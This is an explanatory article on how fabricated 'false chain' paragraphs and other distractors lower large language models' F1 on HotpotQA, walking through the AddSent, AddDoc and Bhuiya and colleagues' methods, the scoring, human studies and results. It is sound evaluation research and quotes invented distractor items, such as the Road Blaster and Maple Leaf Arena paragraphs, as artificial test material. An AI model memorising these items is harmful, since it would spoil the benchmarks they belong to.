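# How misleading and irrelevant paragraphs affect question answering by large language models

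## What does an F1 drop under fake paragraphs measure?

Large language models often answer questions from text that a user or a search tool has placed in the prompt. Some of that text is usually irrelevant, and some of it may lead to a wrong answer. To measure the effect, researchers ask a model the same question twice, keeping the useful evidence the same and changing the passages around it. They usually report the result as a drop in F1, which measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of a reference answer.

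*Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler, 2024) gives an example with OpenAI's GPT-4, then the strongest model available. The question was who created the 2003 remake of an overhead-view vehicular combat arcade game that Bally Midway developed in 1983, without naming the game. One Wikipedia paragraph identifies the game as Spy Hunter, and another names Adam Dawes as the creator of its remake, Highway Pursuit. GPT-4 answered "Adam Dawes". The researchers then added two fake paragraphs, one about Road Blaster, a 1983 vehicular combat game from Atari Corporation, and one about its 2003 remake by Jonathan Fields. With these added, GPT-4 answered "Jonathan Fields".

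The correct answer was still Dawes. The question is about a Bally Midway game, and Road Blaster is an Atari game in the fake paragraph, so a careful reader can rule out Fields without knowing arcade history.

Questions like this are called multi-hop because the reader has to combine facts from two or more passages. The reader must first identify the game as Spy Hunter and then look for its remake. Spy Hunter is the bridge entity, the thing found in the first step and needed for the second. The two paragraphs that hold the evidence are the gold paragraphs, and any passage that does not support the correct answer is a distractor. The two Road Blaster paragraphs form a false chain that leads through its own bridge entity to a wrong answer.

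### The HotpotQA distractor setting

The Spy Hunter question comes from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a set of 112,779 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. For most questions, the pair came from two articles joined by a hyperlink, and the linked article supplied the bridge entity. For example, to answer when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, a reader must first identify the bridge entity, Thom Yorke. Other questions are comparisons that need both paragraphs but no bridge entity, such as whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country. When Yang and colleagues checked 100 of the evaluation questions by hand, 42 required the reader to find a bridge entity and then take a second step, 27 were comparisons, and six needed only one of the two paragraphs.

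In the test's distractor setting, the model receives the two gold paragraphs and eight others in shuffled order. Yang and colleagues found the eight by using the question as a search query and ranking Wikipedia paragraphs by tf-idf, a score based on shared words and word pairs that gives rare ones more weight. So even the ordinary distractors share vocabulary with the question. They lowered the F1 of the neural network that Yang and colleagues trained in 2018 from 63.6 with the gold paragraphs alone to 58.3 with all ten.

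Bhuiya and colleagues replaced one ordinary distractor with each fake paragraph, so the total stayed at ten. The comparison is therefore between two gold paragraphs with eight retrieved ones, and two gold paragraphs with, say, six retrieved ones and two fakes. The first score already includes any loss from ordinary distractors, so the F1 drop measures the additional loss from the fakes. A longer prompt cannot explain the drop, because the number of paragraphs is the same and the fakes were on average slightly shorter than the originals.

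### How the scoring works

HotpotQA took its two main scores from *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier reading test. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to the reference after some tidying. The scoring script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, puts both answers in lower case and removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the" before comparing them. F1 gives partial credit. The script counts the words that the two answers share and computes:

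- precision = shared words / words in the model's answer
- recall = shared words / words in the reference
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Take "Adam Dawes" as the reference, and suppose that the model answers "Adam Dawes created it". Two of its four words are in the reference, so precision is 2/4. Both reference words are in the answer, so recall is 2/2. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. Some other possible answers:

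| Model's answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Dawes | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1.00 | yes |
| Adam Dawes created it | 2/4 | 2/2 | 0.67 | no |
| Adam Dawes or Jonathan Fields | 2/5 | 2/2 | 0.57 | no |
| Adam Fields | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | no |
| Jonathan Fields | 0/2 | 0/2 | 0 | no |

The script does this for each question and averages the results. Papers usually multiply the average by 100. Yes/no questions follow a stricter rule, under which "Yes, both are" scores zero against the reference "yes".

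The table shows that F1 can be a poor measure of correctness. A right answer in a short sentence loses a third of its credit, while a wrong name that shares a word with the right one gets half credit. The answer "Jonathan Fields" shows that the model followed the false chain, but a refusal to answer would also score zero, so the score alone can't distinguish the two.

How much wordiness affects F1 depends on the prompt. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) includes a test of GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long personal conversations, with three different instructions for how to answer. Average F1 ranged from 18.7 to 52.9, almost entirely because some instructions produced longer answers. The problem is smaller on HotpotQA, where answers are mostly short names and dates, but it remains. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho,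 Huang and colleagues (2025) had eight models answer HotpotQA questions and had other models judge whether the answers were right. Mixtral 8x7B scored an F1 of 26.1, and Gemma 2 9B scored 72.9. The judge that agreed best with people accepted 84.6% of Mixtral's answers and 88.7% of Gemma's, a gap of about 4 points compared with 47 in F1.

Two answers that Ho and colleagues print illustrate the same point. When the reference was "stroke", one model replied that Anselmo Duarte died due to complications from a stroke. When the reference was "actor", another model listed five professions, beginning with actor. Each answer has one matching word out of eight, so each scores 0.22 by the HotpotQA formula. Human annotators marked the stroke answer right and the list wrong.

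Some reference answers are doubtful. *CMASS* (2026) lists HotpotQA questions whose reference answer is out of date, such as the number of times an author has made the Booker Prize shortlist, and others that always had more than one possible answer. Crowd workers in the HotpotQA study scored an F1 of only 91.4 against each other's answers. These problems lower a model's score with or without fake paragraphs, so they affect the level of F1 much more than the drop.

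### A fall from 80 to 60

Longer answers could account for some of the drop in F1, if fake paragraphs made models wordier. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two-word reference answers. It gets 80 exactly right and scores zero on the other 20, so its average F1 is 80. With fake paragraphs added, the average falls to 60. This could happen because 20 right answers became wrong. It could also happen with no right answers becoming wrong, if 60 of them grew by two words, as from "Adam Dawes" to "Adam Dawes created it". Those 60 would each score about 67 instead of 100, which would also bring the average to 60.

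Exact match (EM) helps distinguish wrong answers from wordier ones. If 20 out of 100 answers become wrong, EM and F1 both fall by 20 points, but if 60 exact answers become wordier, EM falls by 60 points and F1 by less. In the experiments of Bhuiya and colleagues, EM fell by slightly or clearly fewer points than F1 for every model with both scores. If exact answers had merely become longer, we would expect EM to fall more than F1. Answers that were already inexact could have grown longer still, lowering F1 without affecting EM, but wrong answers are the likelier explanation for most of the drop. The researchers also told the models to keep the final answer to five words, which limits how wordy it can become.

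A fall in F1 from 80 to 60 is a drop of 20 points, or 25% in relative terms. A fall from 40 to 20 is also 20 points, but the relative drop is 50%. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Papers tend to put the relative figure, which looks larger, in the abstract, as Bhuiya and colleagues do with their "up to 45%".

Relative drops and drops in points can rank models differently. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) ran models on eleven tests, first with no distractors and then with several kinds, including hard distractors that a language model had written to suit each question. Its headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model whose average fell from 32.4 to 6.3, a loss of 26.1 points. Google's much stronger Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 77.8 to 48.0, a smaller relative drop (38%) but a larger loss in points (29.8).

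These percentages also aren't comparable with those from HotpotQA, because Lee and colleagues start from a prompt with no distractors, while Bhuiya and colleagues start from one that already has eight. The averages differ too. Lee and colleagues combine the eleven scores with a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down.

### Four kinds of added text

"Distractor" covers passages that have little in common. Made-up sentences to go with the Spy Hunter question show the range:

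| Kind of text | Example | Is "Adam Dawes" in dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Peaches originated in China. | No |
| Related but harmless | Bally Midway made games for arcades. | No |
| False chain | Atari developed Road Blaster in 1983. Jonathan Fields remade it in 2003. | No |
| Contradiction | Jonathan Fields, not Adam Dawes, created Highway Pursuit. | Yes |

"Harmless" here means only that the passage contains no rival answer to the question, and such a passage can still mislead. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about Abraham Lincoln's date of birth and a passage with the birth date of his son Robert. Nothing in the passage is false or conflicts with the right answer, but it contains the name Lincoln and a date of birth, so a careless reader could answer 1843. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues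 (2025) also class such passages as non-conflicting when they sort search results. If the question is when the Titanic set sail, a page about the ship dropping anchor in Queenstown a day later does not count as a conflict, and the model should simply give the sailing date.

A false chain is harder to tell from a contradiction, because both give the model a wrong candidate answer. The difference is that the passages in a false chain could all be true together, while in a contradiction one of them has to be wrong. Atari could have made Road Blaster, and Fields could have remade it, even if Dawes remade Spy Hunter. The model can go wrong only by taking Road Blaster for the game in the question. To explain contradictions to participants in a user study, Bhuiya and colleagues used an example in which Adrian Holloway appoints the Kellock-Taschereau Commission in one source and Lyon Mackenzie appoints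 it in the other.

Readers cannot resolve that contradiction by reading closely. They have to decide which source to trust, or already know the answer. Researchers disagree on what a model should do. Cattan and colleagues want it to disregard the unreliable source when the conflict comes from misinformation, prefer the newer source when the other is out of date, and report both sides when experts disagree. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, hold that a model given a passage that supports a wrong answer should ignore the supplied text and rely on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it remembers from training. F1 against a single reference does not account for any of this. A model that reports both names, which may be the most sensible reply to a real contradiction, scores 0.57, as the table above shows.

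Labels in the literature often don't separate paragraphs that contradict the correct answer from those that don't. Liu and colleagues call any passage that supports an incorrect answer "counterfactual", which puts the paragraph about Jonathan Fields in the same class as a denial that Dawes created Highway Pursuit. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) uses an even broader label, "distracting", for contradictions, misleading facts and text that merely mentions something from the question. *ConflictScore* (2026) uses a narrower definition, counting a conflict only if at least one document supports a claim and at least one contradicts it, as when one passage dates the University of Warsaw to 1816 and another to some other year.

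The meaning of an F1 drop depends heavily on whether the fake paragraphs contradict the gold evidence. If they do, part of the drop may come from reasonable doubt about which source is right. As long as the fake paragraphs don't contradict it, a model that answers "Jonathan Fields" because of Road Blaster has misread the question or the paragraphs.

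## How are the fake paragraphs made, and does the right answer stay right?

Whether a fake paragraph contradicts the gold evidence depends on how researchers make it. They usually start with original material, such as the question or a gold paragraph, change a detail, and write text to fit the change. The right answer stays right if the change is large enough that the new text and the gold evidence can both be true, but the new text may also answer the original question if the change is too small.

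This approach is older than large language models (LLMs). Researchers first used it, through methods called AddSent and AddDoc, on neural networks trained for one particular test.

### AddSent: one extra sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one sentence to the end of a SQuAD paragraph. SQuAD questions are simpler than those in HotpotQA because each comes with one paragraph that contains the answer. One question asks which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. A network called BiDAF correctly answered John Elway, but it answered Jeff Dean after Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV".

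AddSent makes such sentences in four steps. Take the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes details in the question. It swaps ordinary nouns and adjectives for their opposites, and names and numbers for others that occur in similar contexts. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the right one from a fixed list of 26 types. The right answer here is a proper noun, for which the list has "Central Park".
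3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the changed question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers each correct the sentence, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

AddSent tries up to five sentences for each question on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A milder version, AddOneSent, picks one of the sentences at random.

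Jia and Liang tested sixteen models, whose average F1 fell from 75.4 on the original paragraphs to 36.4 with AddSent and about 47 with AddOneSent. In four models that they examined more closely, 96.6% of the answers that went from right to wrong under AddSent came from the added sentence, which shared words with the question but did not answer it.

The right answer almost always stayed right. Jia and Liang read 100 of the sentences that had fooled BiDAF and found one that could pass as a real answer to the question. In that case, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which hardly changed the meaning.

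LLMs may share some of this weakness. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that its models scored substantially lower on adversarial reading questions, including those of Jia and Liang, than on ordinary SQuAD. Some of the adversarial questions came from Dynabench, where people write questions meant to defeat a model, so the gap doesn't show how much the extra sentences alone lowered the scores.

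### AddDoc: whole documents

Unlike SQuAD, HotpotQA has multi-hop questions, which are meant to require combining information from two paragraphs. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, wanted to know whether models that did well on HotpotQA were really doing this. One question asks what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. A model is supposed to identify his father as Peter Schmeichel and then look up Peter's award. But if only one paragraph mentions a 1992 IFFHS vote, a model can find the answer there without identifying his father. Jiang and Bansal found shortcuts like this in 26 of 50 questions with a bridge entity.

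Some questions meant to require several steps can be answered in one, partly because the ordinary distractors are weak. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) reports a hand count of 100 such questions, in which 35 had a one-step answer only because of weak distractors. In most of these cases, the distractors contained nothing else of the right type, so a question asking for a city, for example, came with only one plausible city. Only 27 of the 100 questions required more than one step.

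AddDoc supplies the missing competing answer by altering a copy of a real paragraph. In one of Jiang and Bansal's examples, one gold paragraph mentions that the singer Sachin Warrier used to work for Tata Consultancy Services, and the other gives the company's headquarters as Mumbai, which is the correct answer. AddDoc copies the company paragraph and changes "Mumbai" to "Delhi". The copy now contradicts the original, so AddDoc also replaces the company's name with the title of another HotpotQA paragraph, chosen at random. Here the title was Valencia Street Circuit, a racetrack, so the finished paragraph describes an Indian IT company called Valencia Street Circuit Limited, with headquarters in Delhi.

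A model that only searches for the word "headquartered" now finds two cities, but starting from Warrier still leads to just one, because nothing connects him to Valencia Street Circuit. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 examples and found no fake answer that contradicted the right one.

A model could have spotted the fakes by their random titles, since no other paragraph would mention those titles. So for each fake, Jiang and Bansal added a real paragraph that contains the same title. The fakes and these added paragraphs replaced ordinary distractors, so the number of paragraphs stayed the same.

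Jiang and Bansal reported exact match instead of F1, because their fake answers often share words with the right ones. "World's Best Defender" would get an F1 of 0.67 against the reference "World's Best Goalkeeper". With four fakes for each gold paragraph that held the answer, their baseline model fell from 42.3 to 26.7. F1 scores on their questions come from *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering* (2020), which covers several stronger models:

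| Model | F1, ordinary distractors | F1, AddDoc | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on HotpotQA | 77.0 | 65.2 | 11.8 |
| SAE | 80.2 | 61.1 | 19.1 |
| HGN | 82.2 | about 78.9 | about 3.3 |
| RoBERTa, trained on single-hop questions only | 66.7 | 63.7 | 3.0 |

SAE and HGN were among the best HotpotQA systems of the time, and their developers had trained both to pick out the supporting sentences as well as the answer. One lost 19 points and the other about 3, so a high score on the ordinary test did not predict how well a model would do on AddDoc.

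The two RoBERTa models in the table have the same design and read each paragraph separately, but one was trained on all of HotpotQA and the other only on SQuAD and HotpotQA's single-hop questions. Training on all of HotpotQA raised the ordinary score by 10 points but the AddDoc score by only 1.5. Much of what the model learned from the multi-hop questions seems to have been shortcuts for answering them.

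### Why AddDoc did not fool LLMs

By 2024, AddDoc was the most successful method for exposing the weaknesses of models trained on HotpotQA. Bhuiya and colleagues tried its first 2,000 examples on three LLMs:

| Model | F1, ordinary distractors | F1, AddDoc |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 50.3 | 51.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 53.9 | 54.6 |

None of the LLMs did worse, and two improved slightly. Bhuiya and colleagues attribute this to the isolation of AddDoc's documents, which share many words with the question but don't link to other paragraphs in a way that could lead from the question to the wrong answer. (Each does share its borrowed title with one other paragraph, which has nothing to do with the question.) If they are right, matching words alone don't fool LLMs, so a harder test would need linked paragraphs that lead from the question to a wrong answer.

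This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because in their own experiments fake paragraphs that formed no chain also lowered the F1 of every LLM they tested. At least two other things could have helped the LLMs with AddDoc. First, its documents replace distractors that Yang and colleagues had retrieved for their similarity to the question, and half of the replacements are the companion paragraphs, which are irrelevant. Losing some decent distractors may therefore have offset any harm from the fakes. Second, the LLMs had no special training on HotpotQA, and if the RoBERTa comparison is a guide, that training is where the older models picked up the shortcuts that AddDoc exploits.

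### Building a false chain

Bhuiya and colleagues' method gives the model a complete path to a wrong answer. Their example is a question about how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, a Maine ice hockey team, played their home games. One gold paragraph names the arena as the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, and the other gives its capacity as 4,000, with 3,677 seats.

The method needs the question split in two, in this case into "Which arena the Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games?" and "How many people can the Androscoggin Bank Colisée seat?" Bhuiya and colleagues took such pairs from a study of sub-questions by Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), who had prepared them for 1,000 HotpotQA questions with a bridge entity. They call the sub-questions "human-annotated", but a program wrote the first drafts. A neural network trained on 400 examples predicted where to cut each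 question, and hand-written rules turned the pieces into new questions. People then checked and corrected the results but missed some errors, such as the grammar of the arena question.

The annotators also removed questions that had a wrong reference answer or needed only one step. This makes the test fairer, because some HotpotQA questions are faulty even without fake text. In the hand count of 100 bridge questions above, four had wrong or ambiguous answers.

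A program then analyses the grammar of each sub-question to find what Bhuiya and colleagues call the main entity, the thing the question asks for. This is often the noun attached to the question word, such as "arena" in "which arena". If the question word is the core of the sentence, as in "What is the capacity of the arena?", the program takes the subject, "capacity". Other rules cover relative clauses and questions where the link is less direct. The main entity stays unchanged, so the altered question still asks for the same kind of thing.

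Next, to find a detail to change, the program goes through the other nouns in the sub-question and picks out their modifiers, such as adjectives, numbers and parts of compounds. In the arena question, "home" modifies "games". Bhuiya and colleagues changed the modifiers rather than the nouns because a new noun often turned the question into nonsense.

How the program replaces the detail depends on whether it is a name. If it is, another program identifies its type (such as person, organisation or date) and GPT-4 makes up a new one of the same type. That is presumably how Bally Midway became Atari Corporation in the Spy Hunter example. For an ordinary word like "home", the program blanks it out and uses RoBERTa, here in its original role of filling in missing words, to suggest the ten likeliest replacements. A replacement has to meet three conditions:

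- The similarity between the new question and the old one must be below 0.991, on a scale where 1 means that a language model represents them identically. This removes changes that leave the meaning almost untouched.
- The similarity between the new word and the old one must be below 0.4 by RoBERTa's measure. A rule like this might have caught the swap of "Muslim" for "Islamic".
- RoBERTa must give the new sentence a probability above 0.001, which is meant to keep out nonsense.

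"Playoff" met all three conditions, so the altered question asks where the Maineiacs played their playoff games.

The seating question still names the real arena, so the program masks the name. GPT-4 then receives the altered arena question and the masked seating question, along with the supporting paragraphs and two words that it must not use as answers. It invents an answer to the arena question, puts that into the seating question, and invents an answer to that as well. It writes a paragraph of about 75 to 100 words around each answer. The result is a false chain that runs parallel to the true one:

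| | True chain | False chain |
|---|---|---|
| Games in question | Home games | Playoff games |
| Bridge entity | Androscoggin Bank Colisée | Maple Leaf Arena |
| Seats | 3,677 | 4,500 |

Finally, the two new paragraphs take the place of two ordinary distractors. In the harder version, two false chains replace four.

GPT-4 was instructed to write in the neutral tone of Wikipedia and not to contradict the supporting paragraphs. It didn't always keep to that tone. It wrote of "thrilling playoff games" at an arena with "state-of-the-art facilities", and said that Jonathan Fields had "masterfully recreated" Road Blaster. A model could in principle learn to recognise such prose and ignore it. That would make the test easier, so the odd style is unlikely to have caused the losses.

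The choice of details is a bigger concern. Bally Midway and Atari are different companies, so a reader can rule out Road Blaster. But "home" and "playoff" don't exclude each other, because hockey teams play some of their playoff games at home. The fake paragraph could suggest that the Maineiacs had a second home arena, at least for the playoffs. The best answer is still 3,677, since a gold paragraph uses the words "home games" and the fake one doesn't, but this answer is less clear-cut than "Adam Dawes". The three conditions on the replacement word don't prevent this kind of overlap.

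### Checks for contradictions

The method produced 679 examples. In 547, the altered detail was a name, and in the other 132 it was an ordinary word. Bhuiya and colleagues read all 132 ordinary-word examples and discarded 13 because at least one fake paragraph was contradictory. They also read a random 100 of the 547 examples with altered names and found no contradictions.

The difference makes sense because another company or year usually means a clearly different thing, while another adjective may not. The weaker kind of example also got the more thorough check. For the names, finding no contradictions in 100 examples is good evidence that they are rare, but it is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or about 16 of the 547.

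At least one contradiction did get through. In the user study described below, two of the five participants marked the same five questions as contradictory. Bhuiya and colleagues rechecked them and agreed about one, which is about 2% of the 49 questions in the study. If that rate held throughout, contradictions could explain a drop in F1 of at most about 2 points, so they are not the main cause of the 12 to 24 points that the LLMs lost on average in the main experiment.

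The researchers counted only contradictions, but a paragraph can make a question ambiguous without contradicting anything, as the Maple Leaf Arena paragraph does. Nobody has counted how many of the 666 remaining examples have this problem, and ambiguous examples could well outnumber the contradictions.

### Can people still find the answer?

Testing the questions on people can reveal ambiguity as well as contradiction. If readers who understand a question keep choosing the wrong answer, something may be wrong with the question. Bhuiya and colleagues recruited five people with at least a college-level education and gave them all the same 49 questions, chosen at random from the examples with fake paragraphs, excluding the 100 that the researchers had already checked.

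The participants did not read the ten paragraphs that the models had to read. They saw only the relevant lines: the sentences that HotpotQA lists as evidence, and the sentences from the fake paragraphs that contained one of the invented answers. They chose from four or five options and then said whether the two sources contradicted each other in a way that made the question impossible to answer. If they said yes, their answer counted as wrong. The researchers summarised the results in three ways:

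| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy: share of all answers that were right | 70.6% |
| Combined accuracy: credit for each question depends on how many people got it right | 84.6% |
| Upper bound: share of questions that at least one person got right | 95.9% |

The combined measure gives a question full credit if "more than 3" people got it right. It gives half credit if exactly two did and no wrong option had more than two votes. As written, the rule leaves out questions that exactly three people got right, which presumably also earned full credit.

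The study had no condition without fake text, so it can't support Bhuiya and colleagues' conclusion that the fake paragraphs "are not an issue for humans". The average of 70.6% means that 72 of the 245 answers counted as wrong. Some of these may have been slips that people would have made anyway, some may have been right answers marked wrong because the participant reported a contradiction, and others may have come from people following the false chain. If the same people would have scored 75% without the fakes, the fakes lowered their score by about 4 points, but if they would have scored 95%, the drop was about 24 points, as much as GPT-3.5 lost in F1.

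The participants also had an easier task than the models, as Bhuiya and colleagues acknowledge, because someone had already found the relevant sentences for them. People who had to search ten paragraphs might do worse, or they might do better, because the full paragraphs contain details that help tell the chains apart.

The 95.9% is less impressive than it looks because some of the options were easy to rule out. The options were the right answer, the two invented answers, and the titles of the gold paragraphs. For the Lewiston question, these would be 3,677, 4,500, Maple Leaf Arena and the titles. Only two are numbers, so anyone who saw that the question asks for a number only had to choose between the right answer and the fake one. If five people guessed between two options, at least one of them would be right 97% of the time.

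The other two scores are stronger evidence that the reference answers remained valid. Guessing between two options would give about 50% on each, and the participants did much better, so most of the questions do seem to have a right answer that people can find. This doesn't show that people are immune to the fakes, and some participants said informally that finding the answer was "a bit tricky" at times.

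Bhuiya and colleagues also say their scores are close to the human results for HotpotQA. Yang and colleagues reported the crowd workers' F1 of 91.4 mentioned earlier and an upper bound of 98.8, which they calculated by taking the best match between any worker's answer and the others' on each question. But those workers wrote their own answers to a different sample of questions, and F1 gave them partial credit for near misses. Their results are too different from a combined accuracy of 84.6% on multiple-choice questions for the comparison to show whether the fake paragraphs did any harm.

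Jia and Liang's older study had the missing condition. They showed crowd workers the original paragraphs as well as the ones with an added sentence, with three workers for each version of each question, and took the majority answer. F1 was as follows:

| | Original | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |
| Average of sixteen models | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |

People lost 13.1 points with AddSent, mostly because of how AddSent works. It tries up to five sentences on each question and keeps the worst result, so a question counts against people if any of up to five groups of workers made a mistake. When Jia and Liang looked at the questions that people got right at first and wrong under AddSent, only 27.3% of the wrong answers came from the added sentence.

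AddOneSent is the fairer comparison because it uses one random sentence. People lost 3.4 points and the models lost about 29, which is the kind of evidence that would support a claim that people are largely unaffected while models are not. An equivalent test for the false chains of Bhuiya and colleagues would give two groups of people the full ten paragraphs, one group with the fakes and one without.

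### Fairness in newer tests

In 2026, researchers are building longer and more varied false chains, usually with an LLM writing all the text. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) start from MuSiQue, a set of questions with two to four steps. They first replace the facts in the true chain with invented ones, so that a model cannot answer from memory. Then, for each step in the question, they add a false chain that leaves the true chain at that step.

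The Lewiston question would have two false chains. One would go wrong at the arena, like the chain that leads to Maple Leaf Arena. The other would identify the right arena but go wrong at the number of seats, perhaps with a paragraph about how many cars its car park can hold. Each false chain continues to the end after it leaves the true one, so the number of fake paragraphs grows quickly with the number of steps. A two-step question can have three, and a four-step question can have ten.

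Yun and colleagues have the LLM change both the name and the relation at each false step, as with seats and parking spaces, to keep the right answer correct. In principle this is a stronger safeguard than swapping one modifier. But they report no manual check for contradictions and no test on people, and they acknowledge that models might recognise the LLM's style.

The lack of checks makes their results harder to interpret. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro scored an F1 of 74.0 with the original gold paragraphs, 62.0 with the rewritten ones, and 57.3 once the false chains were added. The rewriting alone lowered the score by 12 points. Yun and colleagues attribute this drop to the difficulty of setting aside remembered facts. However, some of the rewritten paragraphs may no longer support the new reference answer, in which case even a model that read them perfectly would lose points.

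Some researchers now check distractors for ambiguity. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes a set of training questions for which a large Qwen model wrote distractors that follow part of the true chain and then lead to a wrong conclusion. The researchers discarded any distractor that contained the right answer or made the question ambiguous. Such a filter, if it worked well, would probably have caught the playoff games at Maple Leaf Arena.

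## How far did F1 fall for Llama-2, GPT-4 and the other models tested?

Bhuiya and colleagues tested their fake paragraphs on five LLMs: Meta's Llama-2 in two sizes (13 billion and 70 billion parameters), Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To compare these with older methods, they also trained Longformer, a much smaller network designed for long documents, on HotpotQA's training questions.

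F1 fell for every model. GPT-4's score fell the least, by 7 points with two fake paragraphs and 14 with four. The other models' scores fell by between 12 and 24 points on average. These results date from 2024, and all six models are now several generations old.

### The prompt and the significance test

Each model answered every question twice, once with the original ten HotpotQA paragraphs and once with fake paragraphs replacing two or four of the ordinary distractors. The models were instructed to use only the paragraphs provided, split the question into sub-questions, answer those in turn, and give a final answer of no more than five words.

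The prompt was "few-shot", meaning it included worked examples. In one, the question is which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The example breaks this into two questions, first who played Archer (Shirley Temple) and then which position Temple held (Chief of Protocol).

So the models did not have to work out that the questions had several steps, but they could still make a mistake at any step. In the Spy Hunter question, a model that takes Road Blaster as the answer to the first sub-question then has to find who remade Road Blaster. The correct answer to that, given in the fake paragraphs, is Jonathan Fields.

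Prompting Llama-2-13B to work through sub-questions step by step did not raise its F1. In a preliminary run on HotpotQA, it scored 50.8 with an ordinary few-shot prompt and 47.9 with the step-by-step one. Its recall rose slightly, from 57.5 to 59.9, but its precision fell because it often added explanations to its answers. The main experiment used the step-by-step format both with and without the fake paragraphs, so the format affects the scores themselves more than the drop between them. Adding the fake paragraphs also lowered Llama-2's F1 with other prompting methods.

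Bhuiya and colleagues used a one-sided t-test to check whether the losses could be due to chance. The test estimates how likely a fall at least this large would be if the fake paragraphs made no difference, counting only falls. They report a probability below 5% for all their results unless they say otherwise. This is good evidence that the fake paragraphs lowered the scores, but it doesn't show that one model's drop was larger than another's, or that four fake paragraphs did more harm than two, because those are separate comparisons.

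### Average losses

The table below gives the average scores for every model except GPT-4, which had a separate, smaller test. Some drops differ by 0.1 from the gap between the two scores because of rounding.

| Model | F1 before | F1 with fakes | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 12.0 | 26% |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 14.5 | 21% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 | 19.7 | 29% |
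| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 24.4 | 32% |
| Longformer | 82.1 | 62.2 | 19.8 | 24% |

Llama-2-13B lost the fewest F1 points, partly because it had the lowest starting score, less than half the maximum even without fake paragraphs. Llama-2-70B lost the smallest share of its starting score, and Llama-2-13B ranked in the middle on that measure.

GPT-3.5's drop in exact match (EM), from 63.4 to 39.9, was similar to its drop in F1. The two measures differed more for the two models with the lowest EM scores. Llama-2-13B lost 7.2 points of EM (from 30.9 to 23.6), compared with 12.0 of F1, and Mixtral lost 15.6 points of EM (from 50.4 to 34.8), compared with 19.7 of F1.

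An exact answer always gets full F1, so any F1 beyond a model's EM comes from answers that match only in part. For Llama-2-13B, this partial credit shrank from 14.9 points to 10.2, which accounts for about 40% of its F1 drop. Some of those answers may have gone from right but wordy to wrong, while others may only have become wordier. GPT-3.5 had the largest drop in the table, but its partial credit shrank by just 1 point. Nearly all of its loss came from fewer exact answers, so wordiness is a poor explanation for it.

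Without the fakes, Mixtral and Llama-2-70B had almost the same F1, but Llama-2-70B scored 3.7 points higher on EM. With the fakes, Llama-2-70B scored about 5 points higher on both measures.

### High scores without fakes did not predict small losses

GPT-3.5 scored 9.5 points of F1 higher than Llama-2-70B on ordinary HotpotQA, but half a point lower once the paragraphs included false chains. The half-point difference is too small to matter, but someone who had picked GPT-3.5 for its higher ordinary score would have gained nothing from that choice when false chains were present.

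Among the four LLMs in the table, those with higher starting F1 scores lost more points. The relative drops show no clear trend: from the weakest model to the strongest, they were 26%, 21%, 29% and 32%. GPT-4 started highest of all but doesn't fit the pattern of larger drops from higher scores, whether the drop is measured in points or as a percentage.

Longformer is a different case because Bhuiya and colleagues trained it three times over on the full HotpotQA training set. It had the highest ordinary score in the table, but it lost about as many points as Mixtral, which had no such training. This resembles the AddDoc results, where training on HotpotQA raised one network's ordinary score much more than its score with altered paragraphs.

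Ordinary HotpotQA scores have become even less informative since then. In tests by Yun and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored an F1 of 72.9, GPT-4o scored 80.0, and two leading models from 2025, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 81.5 and 80.4. The last three scores are within 2 points of each other, although the models differ in age. Doubtful reference answers and differences in wording probably account for much of the remaining gap to 100, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

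### Two fakes or four

The averages above combine questions that had two fake paragraphs with questions that had four. Here are the two groups separately, with GPT-4 included and relative drops in brackets:

| Model | Two fakes: F1 | Drop | Four fakes: F1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 47.6 → 36.5 | 11.1 (23%) | 40.9 → 26.1 | 14.7 (36%) |
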